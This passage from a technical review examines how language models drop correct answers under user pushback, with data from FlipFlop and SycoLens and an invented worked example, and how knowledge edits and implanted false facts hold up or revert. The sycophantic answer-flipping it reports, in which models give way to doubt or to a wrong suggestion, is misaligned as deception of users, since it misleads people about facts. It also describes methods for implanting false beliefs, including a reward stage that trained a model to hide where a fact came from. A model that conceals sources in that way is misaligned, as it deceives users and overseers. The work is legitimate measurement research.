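| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

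Adding "I don't think so" to "are you sure?" more than doubled the share of correct answers that models abandoned. This plain denial also led models to abandon more correct answers than a denial in which the user claimed to have a PhD.

The overall figure somewhat overstates how easily these models gave up facts, because it includes other kinds of tasks. Three of the seven tasks are mainly about facts: SciQ (science exam questions), ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). On these, models dropped 26.7%, 36.8% and 36.5% of their right answers, an average of 33%. The other four tasks ask the model to spot logical fallacies, match captions to cartoons, check summaries against their sources and answer questions about legal texts. On those, the rates ranged from 33.0% to 49.2% and averaged 44%.

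Results varied much more between models than between tasks. Averaged over all tasks and challenges, GPT-4 abandoned 10.4% of its correct answers, Llama2-13b 58.8% and Llama2-7b 65.5%. Apologies were a poor indicator of answer changes. Claude 2 apologised in 13.5% of conversations but changed its answer in 56.5%. FlipFlop also had no control condition with a neutral follow-up turn.

### Harmful and beneficial flips

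A flip is harmful if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and beneficial if it does the reverse. A flip can also replace one wrong answer with another. In this invented example, two models each answer 100 questions, get 60 right, and change 20 answers after a challenge.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong to right | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 0 | 2 |
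| Flip rate | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 60% → 40% | 60% → 70% |

Models A and B change their answers at the same rate, but Model A abandons a third of its correct answers and corrects none of its mistakes, while Model B abandons one in fifteen correct answers and corrects 35% of its mistakes.

All ten models in FlipFlop were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, but nearly all still became clearly less accurate. The paper's column for wrong answers includes changes from one wrong answer to another, so it doesn't show how many changes corrected the answer.

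*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) compares harmful flips, from a correct answer to a wrong one, with beneficial flips, from wrong to correct, when the pressure comes from other models' answers rather than from a user. Relative to a baseline in which these peers disagreed with one another, making all of them wrong raised harmful flips much more sharply than making all of them right raised beneficial ones. Telling the model to reason step by step, or to reflect before revising, didn't reliably reduce harmful flips while keeping the beneficial ones.

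When a model reverts after a counterfactual edit, it replaces a false answer with the correct one. A model that is good at catching its own mistakes could therefore keep its original facts when a user doubts them and still abandon counterfactual edits, without responding to users in any unusual way.

### Frontier models in 2026

How models from 2023 behaved is a poor guide to current ones. Huang and Zhang used the SycoLens protocol to test eleven frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 replays. Each effect below is the difference from their matched control, the same conversation without the line of pushback.

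On the moral vignettes, "Are you sure?" and two insults, including "You are so stupid", shifted the models' verdicts by only 1.8 to 2.9 percentage points on average. Two firmer disputes, including "I don't think your answer is right", shifted them by 7.5 to 8.8 points, and opinions asserting the opposite verdict shifted them by 12 to 13. Claude Opus 5's verdicts hardly shifted in response to any opinion. GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict in 2 of 24,000 replays of its first answers, both times after "Are you sure?".

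The averages do not show that the shifts caused by disputes and by opposing opinions had a near-zero correlation. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 25.5 points when the user stated a fairly confident opposite opinion and by 4.0 when the user only disputed the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, moving by 13.1 points after an opposite opinion and by 21.7 after a dispute. The two effects remained separate when the researchers reworded every line and tested 80 new vignettes.

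A model's certainty mattered at least as much as the wording. Huang and Zhang asked each moral question 21 times before applying any pressure and recorded how evenly the answers split:

u = 1 − |2p − 1|

where p is the share of answers on one side. If all 21 agree, u is 0. If they split almost evenly, u is close to 1, and the question lies near the model's decision boundary. On questions where at least 4 of the 21 answers went the other way, the opposing opinion's effect was 39.7 points larger than on questions where all 21 agreed. For the mild dispute, the gap was 36.5 points. Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on its ten questions near the boundary, compared with 25.5 overall.

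Models still moved when they were certain. Sonnet 5 shifted by 17.5 points on questions where it had given the same verdict every time. Such questions made up most of the set, so they contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. In a factual test, the same model will therefore have different flip rates on well-known and half-known facts.

The source of the first answer also matters. When Huang and Zhang replaced a model's usual verdict with one it had given only occasionally, nine of ten models readily went back to their usual verdict, almost regardless of what the user said. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned about 39% of these unusual verdicts even when the user agreed with them. Something similar could happen in a test that inserts "Russian" into the conversation as the answer of a model whose edit only half worked. If the model then returned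 to "Persian", the user's doubt would have little to do with it.

Yes-or-no questions bring in a further bias. A model that thinks an action was wrong should say "yes" to "Was it wrong?" and "no" to "Was it acceptable?". Huang and Zhang measure any lean towards one word as

β = P(yes | "wrong?") + P(yes | "acceptable?") − 1

which is zero for a consistent model. Pushback shifted β towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and message and towards "yes" in 9, with no clear shift in the rest. The largest shift was 26.4 points. The yes-or-no format also made the two kinds of pushback rank the models more alike, with a correlation of 0.65. Counting only the question on which a change of verdict means saying "yes" reduced the correlation to 0.34, so the lean towards "no" may account for some of the agreement.

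FlipFlop's results suggest that the direction of the lean depends on the model. On its legal questions, 99.8% of Llama2-7b's flips went from "yes" to "no", compared with 5.1% of GPT-4's. (A model that mostly says "yes" at first can hardly flip any other way, so part of this contrast may come from the first answers.)

SycoLens can separate harmful from beneficial flips only on its arithmetic problems, where the right answer is known. The models had to follow two counters through many rounds of a simple program and say whether one ended above or below a given number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points when the user stated an opposite opinion and 65 when the user mildly disputed the answer. It did so by redoing the calculation. Only 15% of its replies showed calculations without pushback, but 70% to 91% did under most of the civil challenges, and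 the great majority of those replies reached the right answer. Under the opposing opinion, Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, and 98% of its replies without visible working changed the answer. A model can't calculate what language a dictionary is in, so Sonnet 4.6's behaviour here is weak evidence of how it would defend a fact.

### Base models and chat models

Some studies edit base models, which have had only pretraining, and others edit chat models. Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example conversations, and preference training then makes it more likely to give replies that human or automated raters prefer. Researchers have often blamed preference training for sycophancy, since raters tend to like replies that agree with them.

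Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this by comparing successive versions of three open models. One of their three benchmarks, SycEval, challenges answers to 500 mathematical and 500 medical questions. If the model's original answer was right, the user proposes a wrong one, either alone or with a claim of expertise, an argument or an invented citation. Half of these messages come before the question, so only the other half challenge the model in a second turn. The table gives the share of tests in which a right answer became a wrong one.

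| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The base models did worst, and preference training raised the rate in only one of the three models. The other two benchmarks cover agreement with users' opinions and excessive validation in personal advice. Scores on those benchmarks rose from the base version to the final one, but mostly before preference training. Across all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the SFT version scored at least 92% as high as the version after preference training.

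The base models' rates need some caution because these models often produced malformed text, which the researchers had to filter out. Each version's rate also covers only the questions that it first answered correctly. Some of the SFT data came from frontier models that had already gone through preference training, so human preferences may have influenced the pipeline as early as the SFT stage.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* helps explain the high rates for base models. It compares 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Every base model moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when the user wrote only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers. Every chat-tuned version dropped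 its answers more often than its base model did, at every level of certainty. Models seem to learn to follow a suggested answer in pretraining, and to give way to a bare objection in later training. SycEval's users always suggest an answer, so its base models had one to follow.

A larger study, Huang and Cai's *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), complicates this division. It followed 741 versions of models from 30 training lineages, mainly on moral vignettes. In most lineages, models gave way to both bare challenges and opinions even before post-training. Post-training then raised or lowered how much they gave way, typically by about 11 points under an opposing opinion. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict themselves, whereas *Locating Sycophancy* challenged the model's own answers, which may explain some of the disagreement.

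The meaning of "base model" has also changed. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points when the developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining. Recent base models may therefore have been trained on a good deal of chat-like text, while older ones such as GPT-J were probably trained on much less.

A chat model's flip rate is therefore a risky baseline for an edited base model, and vice versa. A base model may keep its answer when the user denies it, yet switch to "Persian" as soon as the user names it. In the retest by Cao and colleagues, edits to GPT2-XL, a base model, also held up better against the denial than against the leading challenge. Base models also need a neutral-turn control more than most models do. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B abandoned 46% of the verdicts written for it when the user said nothing critical.

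The unedited run should use the exact version of the model that the tester edits, on the same facts, rather than a figure borrowed from a closely related chat model. Huang and Cai found that models trained from the same base yield to pressure on different questions, even when their average rates are similar. For Tülu 3 8B, they tried to predict which questions the final model would yield on, starting from its behaviour without pressure. Adding results from the same model just after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with 19% for results from a sibling model with the same base.

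### The range on factual questions

De Marez and colleagues provide the broadest recent figures on facts, from 56 versions of open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They kept facts that a model could produce unprompted, then asked it to choose between the right answer and a plausible wrong one. When the user endorsed the wrong answer, the share of right answers that models abandoned rose with the user's confidence, from 17% for "very unsure" to 47% for "very sure". The share was 55% when an expert endorsed the wrong answer. Messages that named no answer changed fewer than 1% of choices, but they only described the user or offered a reward. Because none disputed the model's answer, this result doesn't show that models keep their answers when a user only expresses doubt.

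The effect of chat tuning in that study depended on size. Small models sometimes became easier to sway, while large ones usually became harder.

The table sets these figures beside others on factual questions. The rates are raw, with no neutral-turn rate subtracted.

| Study | Unedited models and questions | User's message | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | Ten models from 2023, three factual tasks | Five challenges that name no answer, averaged | 27–37% |
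| Tran | Qwen2.5-7B, trivia | Denial | 60% |
| Tran | Qwen2.5-7B, trivia | States a wrong answer | 65% |
| Lee | Qwen3-4B and 8B, OLMo-2 7B, multiple choice | Denial with "Are you sure?", long replies allowed | 4–20% |
| *Locating Sycophancy* | Chat-tuned 7B and 8B models, the fifth of answers they held most firmly | Denial with "Are you sure?" | 6–52% |
| De Marez and colleagues | 56 open models, known facts | Wrong answer endorsed before the model answers | 17–55% |
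| Yang and colleagues | Final versions of three 3B to 8B models, medical questions | Names a wrong answer, sometimes with invented support | 72–82% |

The three models in the last row also corrected 80% to 86% of their wrong medical answers when the user named the right one, so they mostly followed the user whether the user was right or wrong.

Newer models don't always abandon correct answers less often than older ones. The Qwen2.5-7B model that Tran tested did so more often than the 2023 models did on average, and the Qwen3 models that Lee tested did so much less often, though the questions and reply formats differed. All the 2026 figures in the table come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. SycoLens includes frontier models but tests them on moral verdicts and arithmetic.

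The edits therefore shouldn't be blamed for the gap between SycoLens's 2 or 3 points for "Are you sure?" and the 83-point fall that Ma and colleagues measured after ROME edits to Llama-2-7B-chat. In FlipFlop, an unedited Llama2-7b dropped 65.5% of its right answers. FlipFlop used different questions and challenges from Ma and colleagues, so its figure can't serve as a control, but it suggests that much of the 83-point fall could have come from the model's existing tendency to abandon correct answers.

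## Comparing edited facts with facts learned in pretraining

Ma and colleagues measured an 83-point fall after ROME edits, but how much of it appears to be due to editing depends almost entirely on the choice of baseline. Subtracting FlipFlop's 65.5% leaves 17.5 points, whereas subtracting the 4–20% that Lee measured on newer models leaves between 63 and 79 points.

### Why the published rates can't be subtracted

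The experiments differ in nearly everything that affects a flip rate, including who wrote the first answer, whether the user suggested a different one, and how the researchers handled unclear replies. The models' initial confidence in their answers may also have differed greatly.

Using the same model, questions and wording would remove these differences, but the comparison would still be uneven. Most of what the model learned about the Dehkhoda Dictionary in pretraining supports "Persian". That knowledge favors changing the answer when a user doubts the edited answer, "Russian", but keeping it when a user doubts "Persian" in the unedited model. An edited fact could therefore flip more often simply because it is false and contradicts much of what the model learned in pretraining.

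Leading challenges, in which the user suggests an answer, make the imbalance worse. In the mirror-image test, the user suggests "Persian" to the edited model and "Russian" to the unedited one, so the first suggestion is true and the second is false. Gupta and colleagues found that even without editing, Qwen3-4B was far more likely to adopt a correct suggestion than an incorrect one.

When an edit corrects an error, the unedited model starts with a wrong answer, such as "Pierrepont Hill". The models in FlipFlop changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, so the unedited model will probably flip often, and the edit will look firm by comparison. A fairer baseline for the edited answer, "El Cerro del Aripo", is a set of similar facts that the model answered correctly before editing.

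### Three controls

The most direct control is to ask the unedited model the same questions, with the same challenge and the same neutral turn. This keeps the subject, the relation and the fact's popularity the same in both runs, and shows whether the edited model abandons the new answer more often than the unedited model abandons the original. Ma and colleagues ran this control once, asking who wrote *Misery*, and the unedited model kept its answer. A single trial without a flip is compatible with a true flip rate as high as 95%.

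If the edited fact flips more often, the edit may have made the whole model more likely to change its answers when doubted. The tester can check this by challenging the model on unedited facts before and after the edit. Some of these facts should concern the edited subject and others should be unrelated, because a weight edit disturbs inputs more when they resemble the one it targeted. If doubt flips 20% of the unrelated facts before the edit and 30% after it, then 10 percentage points of any gap on the edited fact could come from a general change in the model.

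Ordinary capability benchmarks may miss such a change. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on documents that supported one false fact. The training made no clear difference on three standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. But when the researchers asked whether invented things such as the "Ondari River" were real, the average probability of "real" rose from 0.008 to 0.343. That probability barely changed for things that do exist. No user challenged the models in this test, so the result is only a reason to suspect that they would also be easier to sway.

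The third control uses the same editing method to teach the model facts that don't replace anything it already knows. For example, a tester could invent a dictionary, check that the model has no settled answer about its language, and teach the model that the dictionary is in Russian. If the model gives up this answer when doubted as often as it gives up the Dehkhoda edit, being newly taught is enough to explain the weakness. If it keeps the answer about the invented dictionary much more often, competition from the original answer is a more likely cause.

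Events after the model's training cutoff are a convenient source of such facts, but they can cause two problems. Slocum and colleagues used some surprising ones in their study of implanted facts, and taught the model false versions in which the events hadn't happened. Because the real events were surprising, the unedited model already treated many of the false versions as plausible. It also declined to answer open questions about the events roughly half the time, on the grounds that they came after its cutoff. The trained model still declined about 20% of the time, and the researchers left the refusals out of the scores. An undated fact about an invented subject avoids both problems.

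### The matched comparison in numbers

In the earlier invented example, a tester asked a model "Are you sure?" about 180 successfully edited facts, and 72 of the new answers flipped. Suppose the unedited model gave the original answer to all 180 questions, and the tester now runs the same two conversations with it.

| Model | Flips after "Are you sure?" | Flips after the neutral turn | Flips due to the challenge |
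|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 72 (40.0%) | 9 (5.0%) | 35.0 points |
| Unedited | 36 (20.0%) | 3 (1.7%) | 18.3 points |
| Difference | 20.0 points | 3.3 points | 16.7 points |

The table counts flips and not reversions because the unedited model has no earlier answer to return to. Doubt alone costs the unedited model 18.3 points, slightly more than half of what it costs the edited one. The remaining 16.7 points are the excess associated with the edit:

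E = (72 − 9)/180 − (36 − 3)/180 = 35.0 − 18.3 = 16.7 points

Since both runs use the same facts, the tester can also compare them fact by fact.

| | Unedited model flips | Unedited model holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited model flips | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Edited model holds | 12 | 96 | 108 |
| Total | 36 | 144 | 180 |

McNemar's test uses only the facts on which the two models behave differently. If editing made no difference to the flip rate, a fact that flips in just one model would be equally likely to flip in either, and the 60 such facts should split about 30 to 30. They split 48 to 12. The test statistic is

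χ² = (48 − 12)²/(48 + 12) = 36²/60 = 21.6

which is far above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about three times in a million.

The test shows that, under this challenge, the edited answers flip more often than the answers they replaced. But it uses the raw flips and ignores the neutral turns, so it doesn't test the 16.7 points. Testing that figure requires an interval for E. Suppose every fact that flips after a neutral turn also flips after the challenge in the same model, and the three neutral flips in the unedited model are among the nine in the edited one. Then the challenge flips 42 facts in the edited model only and 12 in the unedited model only, and an approximate 95% interval for E runs from 9.0 to 24.3 points. With 45 facts and the same proportions, it would run from 1.4 to 31.9 points.

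A large test statistic doesn't show why edited answers flip more often than answers learned in pretraining. The model may hold the edited answers less firmly, the original answers may still be competing with them, or editing may have made the model more likely to change any answer when a user doubts it. The result applies only to the model, editing method and wording tested.

The test assumes that each fact gets one reply per condition and that the facts are independent. If the tester made all 180 edits in a single model, damage from some edits could make many other facts flip together, and the true uncertainty would be larger than calculated. Editing one fact at a time and restoring the original weights before the next edit avoids this problem.

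### Matching on confidence

A model may abandon an edited fact more often just because it was less sure of that fact before the challenge. Huang and Zhang found that even a mild dispute shifted unedited models' answers far more on questions they had answered inconsistently without pressure. A difference in confidence could easily produce a gap of 16.7 points.

A tester can measure the model's confidence by asking each question 20 times before any challenge, using several wordings and a nonzero sampling temperature, and recording how often the most common answer appears. The direct prompt is a poor choice for this test because ROME and MEMIT optimise for it, so the edited model will look more certain than it does when a user asks in ordinary words.

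In the invented example, suppose the tester calls an answer firm if it appears all 20 times and unsteady otherwise.

| Answer before the challenge | Flips, unedited model | Flips, edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 21 of 150 (14%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Unsteady | 15 of 30 (50%) | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| All | 36 of 180 (20%) | 72 of 180 (40%) |

The edited model has far more unsteady answers. If its 100 firm and 80 unsteady answers had flipped at the unedited model's rates, the total would have been 0.14 × 100 + 0.50 × 80 = 54, or 30%. So 10 points of the 20-point gap come from lower confidence, and edited answers still flip 10 points more often than equally confident answers from pretraining. (These are raw flips, and a real analysis would subtract the neutral turns within each row.)

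Both gaps are worth reporting. The full 20-point gap is the relevant one for judging whether a patched chatbot will keep its corrections, since low confidence is one way an edit can be weak. The 10 points that remain after matching help readers judge whether edited facts are fragile for some further reason.

Besides confidence in the new answer, the comparison needs to match how plausible that answer was before the edit. Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the unedited model gave to each of 24 false facts in two-option questions. On most of their measures, that probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well the fact was implanted. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted the outcome much less well. A tester who records the probability of each new answer, such as "Russian", before the edit can check whether the facts that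 flip are mainly those with a low initial probability.

### Implanted facts under pressure

The closest comparison is in *Believe It or Not*, where Slocum and colleagues tested a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit and synthetic document finetuning, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They grouped the false facts by plausibility. The most plausible ones concerned events after the model's cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS. The second group contained conceivable but false recent events, and the third contained technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The last group contained claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

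Synthetic document finetuning imitates pretraining more closely than ROME does. It trains the model on about 20 million tokens of varied documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. Models usually began to learn a fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the most implausible facts required more. Varying the documents made little difference to how models answered direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved their use of the fact in related problems.

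Besides the self-scrutiny instruction and the request to find an error in a text that assumed the false fact, the models went through a four-turn debate. Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions that followed from the false fact and tried to persuade the edited model to drop it. Models edited only through a system prompt often dropped it. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it, and many argued back with details from the invented background. AlphaEdit performed poorly here too. The paper plots these rates but doesn't list them, so only broad differences can be compared.

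The results were similar when the researchers confronted trained models with outside facts that contradicted the implanted one. The models tended to reply that the matter needed "a nuanced understanding" and continued as before. Throughout the study, however, implanted facts that contradicted basic world knowledge were brittle. In the test that asked for an error, models sometimes rejected a false fact more readily if the user attributed the text to another model.

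Slocum and colleagues also considered whether the trained models were only pretending to believe the false facts. They told an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true. It kept up the pretence well on ordinary questions but poorly when asked to scrutinise its answers. In scenarios where the false answer would cause real harm, it also abandoned the technical falsehoods and false recent events more often than the trained models did.

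The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, told it to think critically about possible contradictions, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. No method of lengthening the reasoning consistently brought back the true facts, and the model switched between the implanted and true facts partway through in at most 10% of cases. Lee's results suggest that longer replies would bring back more original answers. That prediction may not hold for facts implanted this way, although no user challenged an answer in the Qwen3-32B test.

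None of these tests measures how well an unedited model keeps to a true fact under the same pressure, but an experiment by Slocum and colleagues comes close. They placed each model in a simulated task with a web search tool. The search returned a detailed account of the truth to a model trained on a false fact, and an equally detailed account of the falsehood to the unedited model. Both models shifted substantially toward the search results. For most types of fact, the unedited model adopted the falsehood about as often as the trained model returned to the truth.

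This is close to a same-fact control, and it suggests that the trained models' return to the truth owed much to a general readiness to follow authoritative text. Here, the push towards pretraining also had no clear advantage over the push away from it. The search tool's detailed account had less effect when it came from a user, though more when the user presented it with greater authority. It had the least effect in a system prompt, but even there it worked much better than merely telling the model to scrutinise its beliefs. Because the account is evidence and names the other answer, the experiment can't settle what would happen after a plain "are you sure?".

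The researchers also compared implanted and genuine facts using probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's hidden states. Probes trained on general knowledge to tell true statements from false ones classified most implanted facts as true and the originals as false, except where the implanted fact was wildly implausible. They did so for facts in system prompts as well as facts from synthetic documents, although the model kept only the latter when challenged. A probe can therefore classify an implanted fact as true even if the model will abandon it when a user doubts it.

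A stricter probe test included a rough control for newly taught facts. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also tested 20 facts they hadn't implanted. A probe that detected only recent training would have misclassified the implanted true facts. The probes still identified most of the implanted false facts, but they missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. This kind of probe therefore had trouble distinguishing the most plausible false facts from genuine knowledge.

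### False facts supplied in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger's study includes a challenge much closer to what a user might type. To avoid a separate training run for every fact, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand facts, each document preceded by its own fact inside a tag in the system prompt. They then put new facts in the tag, so the edit is made in context, but to a specially trained model. In a further stage, they rewarded the model for treating the tagged fact as true without mentioning where it came from.

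In the push-back test, the user first asked what the model knew about the false statement and whether it was accurate. The second message began "Are you sure?" and said that reliable sources and common knowledge contradicted the answer. In the third, the user claimed to have checked authoritative references and told the model to correct itself. The user cited contrary sources in both challenges, which goes beyond simple doubt, but did not give the true answer in either. A fact counted as held only if the model asserted it at the start and again after both challenges.

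| Qwen3-8B with the false fact in the prompt | Conversations in which the fact held |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6% |
| After training on tagged documents | 47% |
| After the further reward stage | 55% |

These figures come from 80 facts with four conversations each, so the original model held a false fact in about two conversations out of 320. A model that called the statement inaccurate at the outset also counts as a failure, so these aren't flip rates, and the original model probably did this often. For the same reason, the 47% and 55% are hard to compare with the rates for unedited models, which count only answers that the model had given.

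In a separate run with 25 facts, models trained on documents about a single fact stuck to it more often than either version that was given facts in the prompt. Results were weakest for facts that contradicted basic knowledge and for events after the training cutoff. The models had no original answer for the later events, so the absence of a competing answer isn't enough to make a fact hold. However, the dates of these events may have made the models more likely to reject them, since they fell after the training data ended.

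Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's hidden states before the user objected. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state from the middle of the model into the words it points towards, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". After the reward stage, the model was less likely to stick to a fact through both rebuttals if that fact had produced more of these words (a rank correlation of −0.37, with a 95% interval from −0.53 to −0.16). In the model without that stage, the correlation was close to zero. The count might help testers match facts on confidence, but they would need to check it on each model.

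The study doesn't report how often the original Qwen3-8B defends true facts against the same two messages. This control would need no new data, because the study's collection of false facts already includes a true counterpart for each one. The tester would ask the original model about the true statement, send the same rebuttals, and, for both the original and edited models, count only the conversations in which the model first asserted its fact.

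## Finding out why the original answer came back

An edited model may return to its original answer because the original fact survived the edit, because the model defers to the user, or because the edit damaged the model. The edit may also be only a shortcut that fails when the conversation changes.

These explanations can be true together, because each can account for a different part of the reversion. Deference can explain why the model gives up "Russian", but not why it settles on "Persian" rather than, say, "Arabic". A surviving memory can explain the choice of "Persian", but it was already there when the model first answered "Russian", so it can't explain by itself why the answer changed.

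### The original fact may have survived

ROME adds one matrix to W, so subtracting that matrix restores W and the model's original answers. MEMIT's changes to each layer can be undone the same way. Someone who has only the edited weights, and not the added matrices, must first estimate what the method added. A user in a conversation can't change the weights, so the question there is whether the user's messages can bring back the original answer.

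Ma and colleagues concluded that edits suppress old answers without erasing them. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for prompts that bring the old answers back. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the direct prompt but the original answer when certain text comes first. In their example, they used ROME to change the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but completed it with Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first.

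The researchers tried three kinds of opening text: a question like this one, the original answer repeated several times, and up to three sentences from Wikipedia about the original answer. None expresses doubt, and the model reads them before it answers. The table shows how often the original answer came back on facts from CounterFact.

| Model | Method | Question | Repeated answer | Wikipedia text |
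|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 38% | 62% | 55% |
| | MEMIT | 37% | 40% | 53% |
| | AlphaEdit | 35% | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 64% | 53% | 56% |
| | MEMIT | 37% | 31% | 35% |
| | AlphaEdit | 41% | 48% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 68% | 49% | 60% |
| | MEMIT | 66% | 79% | 74% |
| | AlphaEdit | 55% | 68% | 73% |

These percentages come from selected cases, so they don't estimate how often edits fail in general. The researchers took facts that each model knew, edited them with ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND, and kept only the cases in which the original answer came back under at least one of the three. They didn't use AlphaEdit to select cases, but its edits still reverted in 35% to 73% of them, so the weakness isn't limited to the three methods used for selection.

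The selection rule also allows a rough calculation. On Llama-3-8B, the reversion rates for the question were 38.4% with ROME, 37.2% with MEMIT and 33.7% with MEND, which add up to 109.3%. If the rates come from the same edits that the researchers used for selection, every case counts at least once in that total, so at most 9.3% of cases can have reverted under more than one method. The original fact was equally well established before all three edits, yet the same question nearly always brought it back under just one of them. A surviving memory may therefore be necessary for a reversion, but the particular edit seems to decide whether it happens. (On Qwen2.5-7B the total is 142%, so the overlap may have been larger.)

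Xie and colleagues then traced where the original answer enters the computation. They ran the edited model on the direct prompt with and without the extra text in front, then copied the hidden state of a single token from the run with the extra text into the run without it, one layer at a time. Copying the state of the last token in the subject's name made the new answer less likely in the earlier layers, while copying the state of the prompt's last token made the original answer more likely than the new one in the later layers.

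Next, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts a vector from the middle of the model into probabilities for the next word. The feed-forward layers consistently lowered the original answer's probability, while some of the later attention layers raised it. Each attention layer consists of several heads, and when the researchers silenced the heads that pointed most strongly to the original answer, its probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points across three models and two editing methods. The new answer gained only 3 to 14 points and remained less likely than the original in every case, so these heads account for only part of the reversion.

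Xie and colleagues also split each head's output matrix into directions, its left singular vectors. In one head of the Llama model edited with ROME, the five top words for the most influential tenth of these directions included the original answer in 72% of cases and the new answer in 4%. They conclude that these directions store the original knowledge.

The heads may instead have copied the original answer from the prompt. All three kinds of opening text are about the original answer and none is about the new one, so copying would produce the same bias towards the original. The results at the subject's name also fit copying. If the model were recalling the old fact from its weights, we would expect the original answer to build up there, but it stayed behind the new answer throughout the earlier layers. The experiments lack a control question about a third answer, such as "Is the Dehkhoda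 Dictionary in Arabic?" If the same heads then raise "Arabic", they are copying.

Another experiment, on unlearning, which trains a model to stop giving certain information, is less open to this objection. The researchers optimised strings of text that made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct give answers it had been refusing to give, and the strings may not have contained those answers. With the strings in the prompt, the average probability of the original answer was 54%, and it dropped to 29% when the researchers removed the most influential tenth of directions from the relevant heads. But the sample had only 50 cases, and unlearning by this method isn't the same as replacing one answer with another.

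If the original fact survives the edit, a user's doubt alone should make the model answer "Persian" far more often than it makes the model give the recorded answers for facts it never learned. If the model stopped answering "Russian" but named other languages as often as Persian, that would be evidence against this explanation.

### Writing the new answer but not choosing it

A model can write the new answer and still choose the original when given both. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this surface compliance in *The Model Agreed, But Didn’t Learn*. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 1,000 zsRE facts, replacing the model's wrong answers with the dataset's correct ones. For example, the unedited model gave Aubert as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit changed the answer to John Russell Hind. They then listed both answers as options and told the model to reply with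 a single letter. In one version, it could also choose "I am uncertain".

They compared AlphaEdit with RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to make a long series of edits, and UltraEdit, which is built for very large numbers of edits. The last column of the table gives the new answer's log-probability minus the original's when the model answers freely.

| Model | Writes the new answer | Chooses it over the original | Chooses it after reading text that supports the original | Margin |
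|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% | 14.0% | – |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 5.9% | 14.40 |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 15.9% | 8.17 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% | 2.95 |

After RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer for 72.5% of the facts but chose it for only 41.9%. If both tests used the same facts, then for at least 30.6% of them the model wrote the new answer but did not choose it. For UltraEdit, the minimum is 21.2%. AlphaEdit's two rates are nearly equal, so their difference gives no useful minimum.

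According to the paper's text, the model chose the new answer less often after editing with RLEdit or UltraEdit than before, but the results table shows increases of 8.2 and 3.6 points, respectively. Neither difference means much, because the unedited model chose the new answer in 33.7% of cases in the main test and about 38% to 41% in a separate check with other wordings. The large difference between AlphaEdit and the other two is much harder to attribute to wording.

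The margin after the direct prompt may be a poor measure of how firmly an edit holds, because a model with a large margin may still return to the original answer when a user presents both. With RLEdit, the margin was 8.17, which means that the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as likely as the original in free text (if the logarithms are natural). The same model still chose the original more often than not.

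Gu and colleagues take these results as evidence that editing didn't overwrite the model's memory. However, the edits trained the model to produce the words "John Russell Hind", not the letter beside them in a list of options. A poor score could mean that the old fact is still stronger, or that the edit works only when the model writes the name. Replacing the original answer, "Aubert", with an unrelated name would help separate these explanations. If the model still didn't choose "John Russell Hind", competition from "Aubert" couldn't be the reason.

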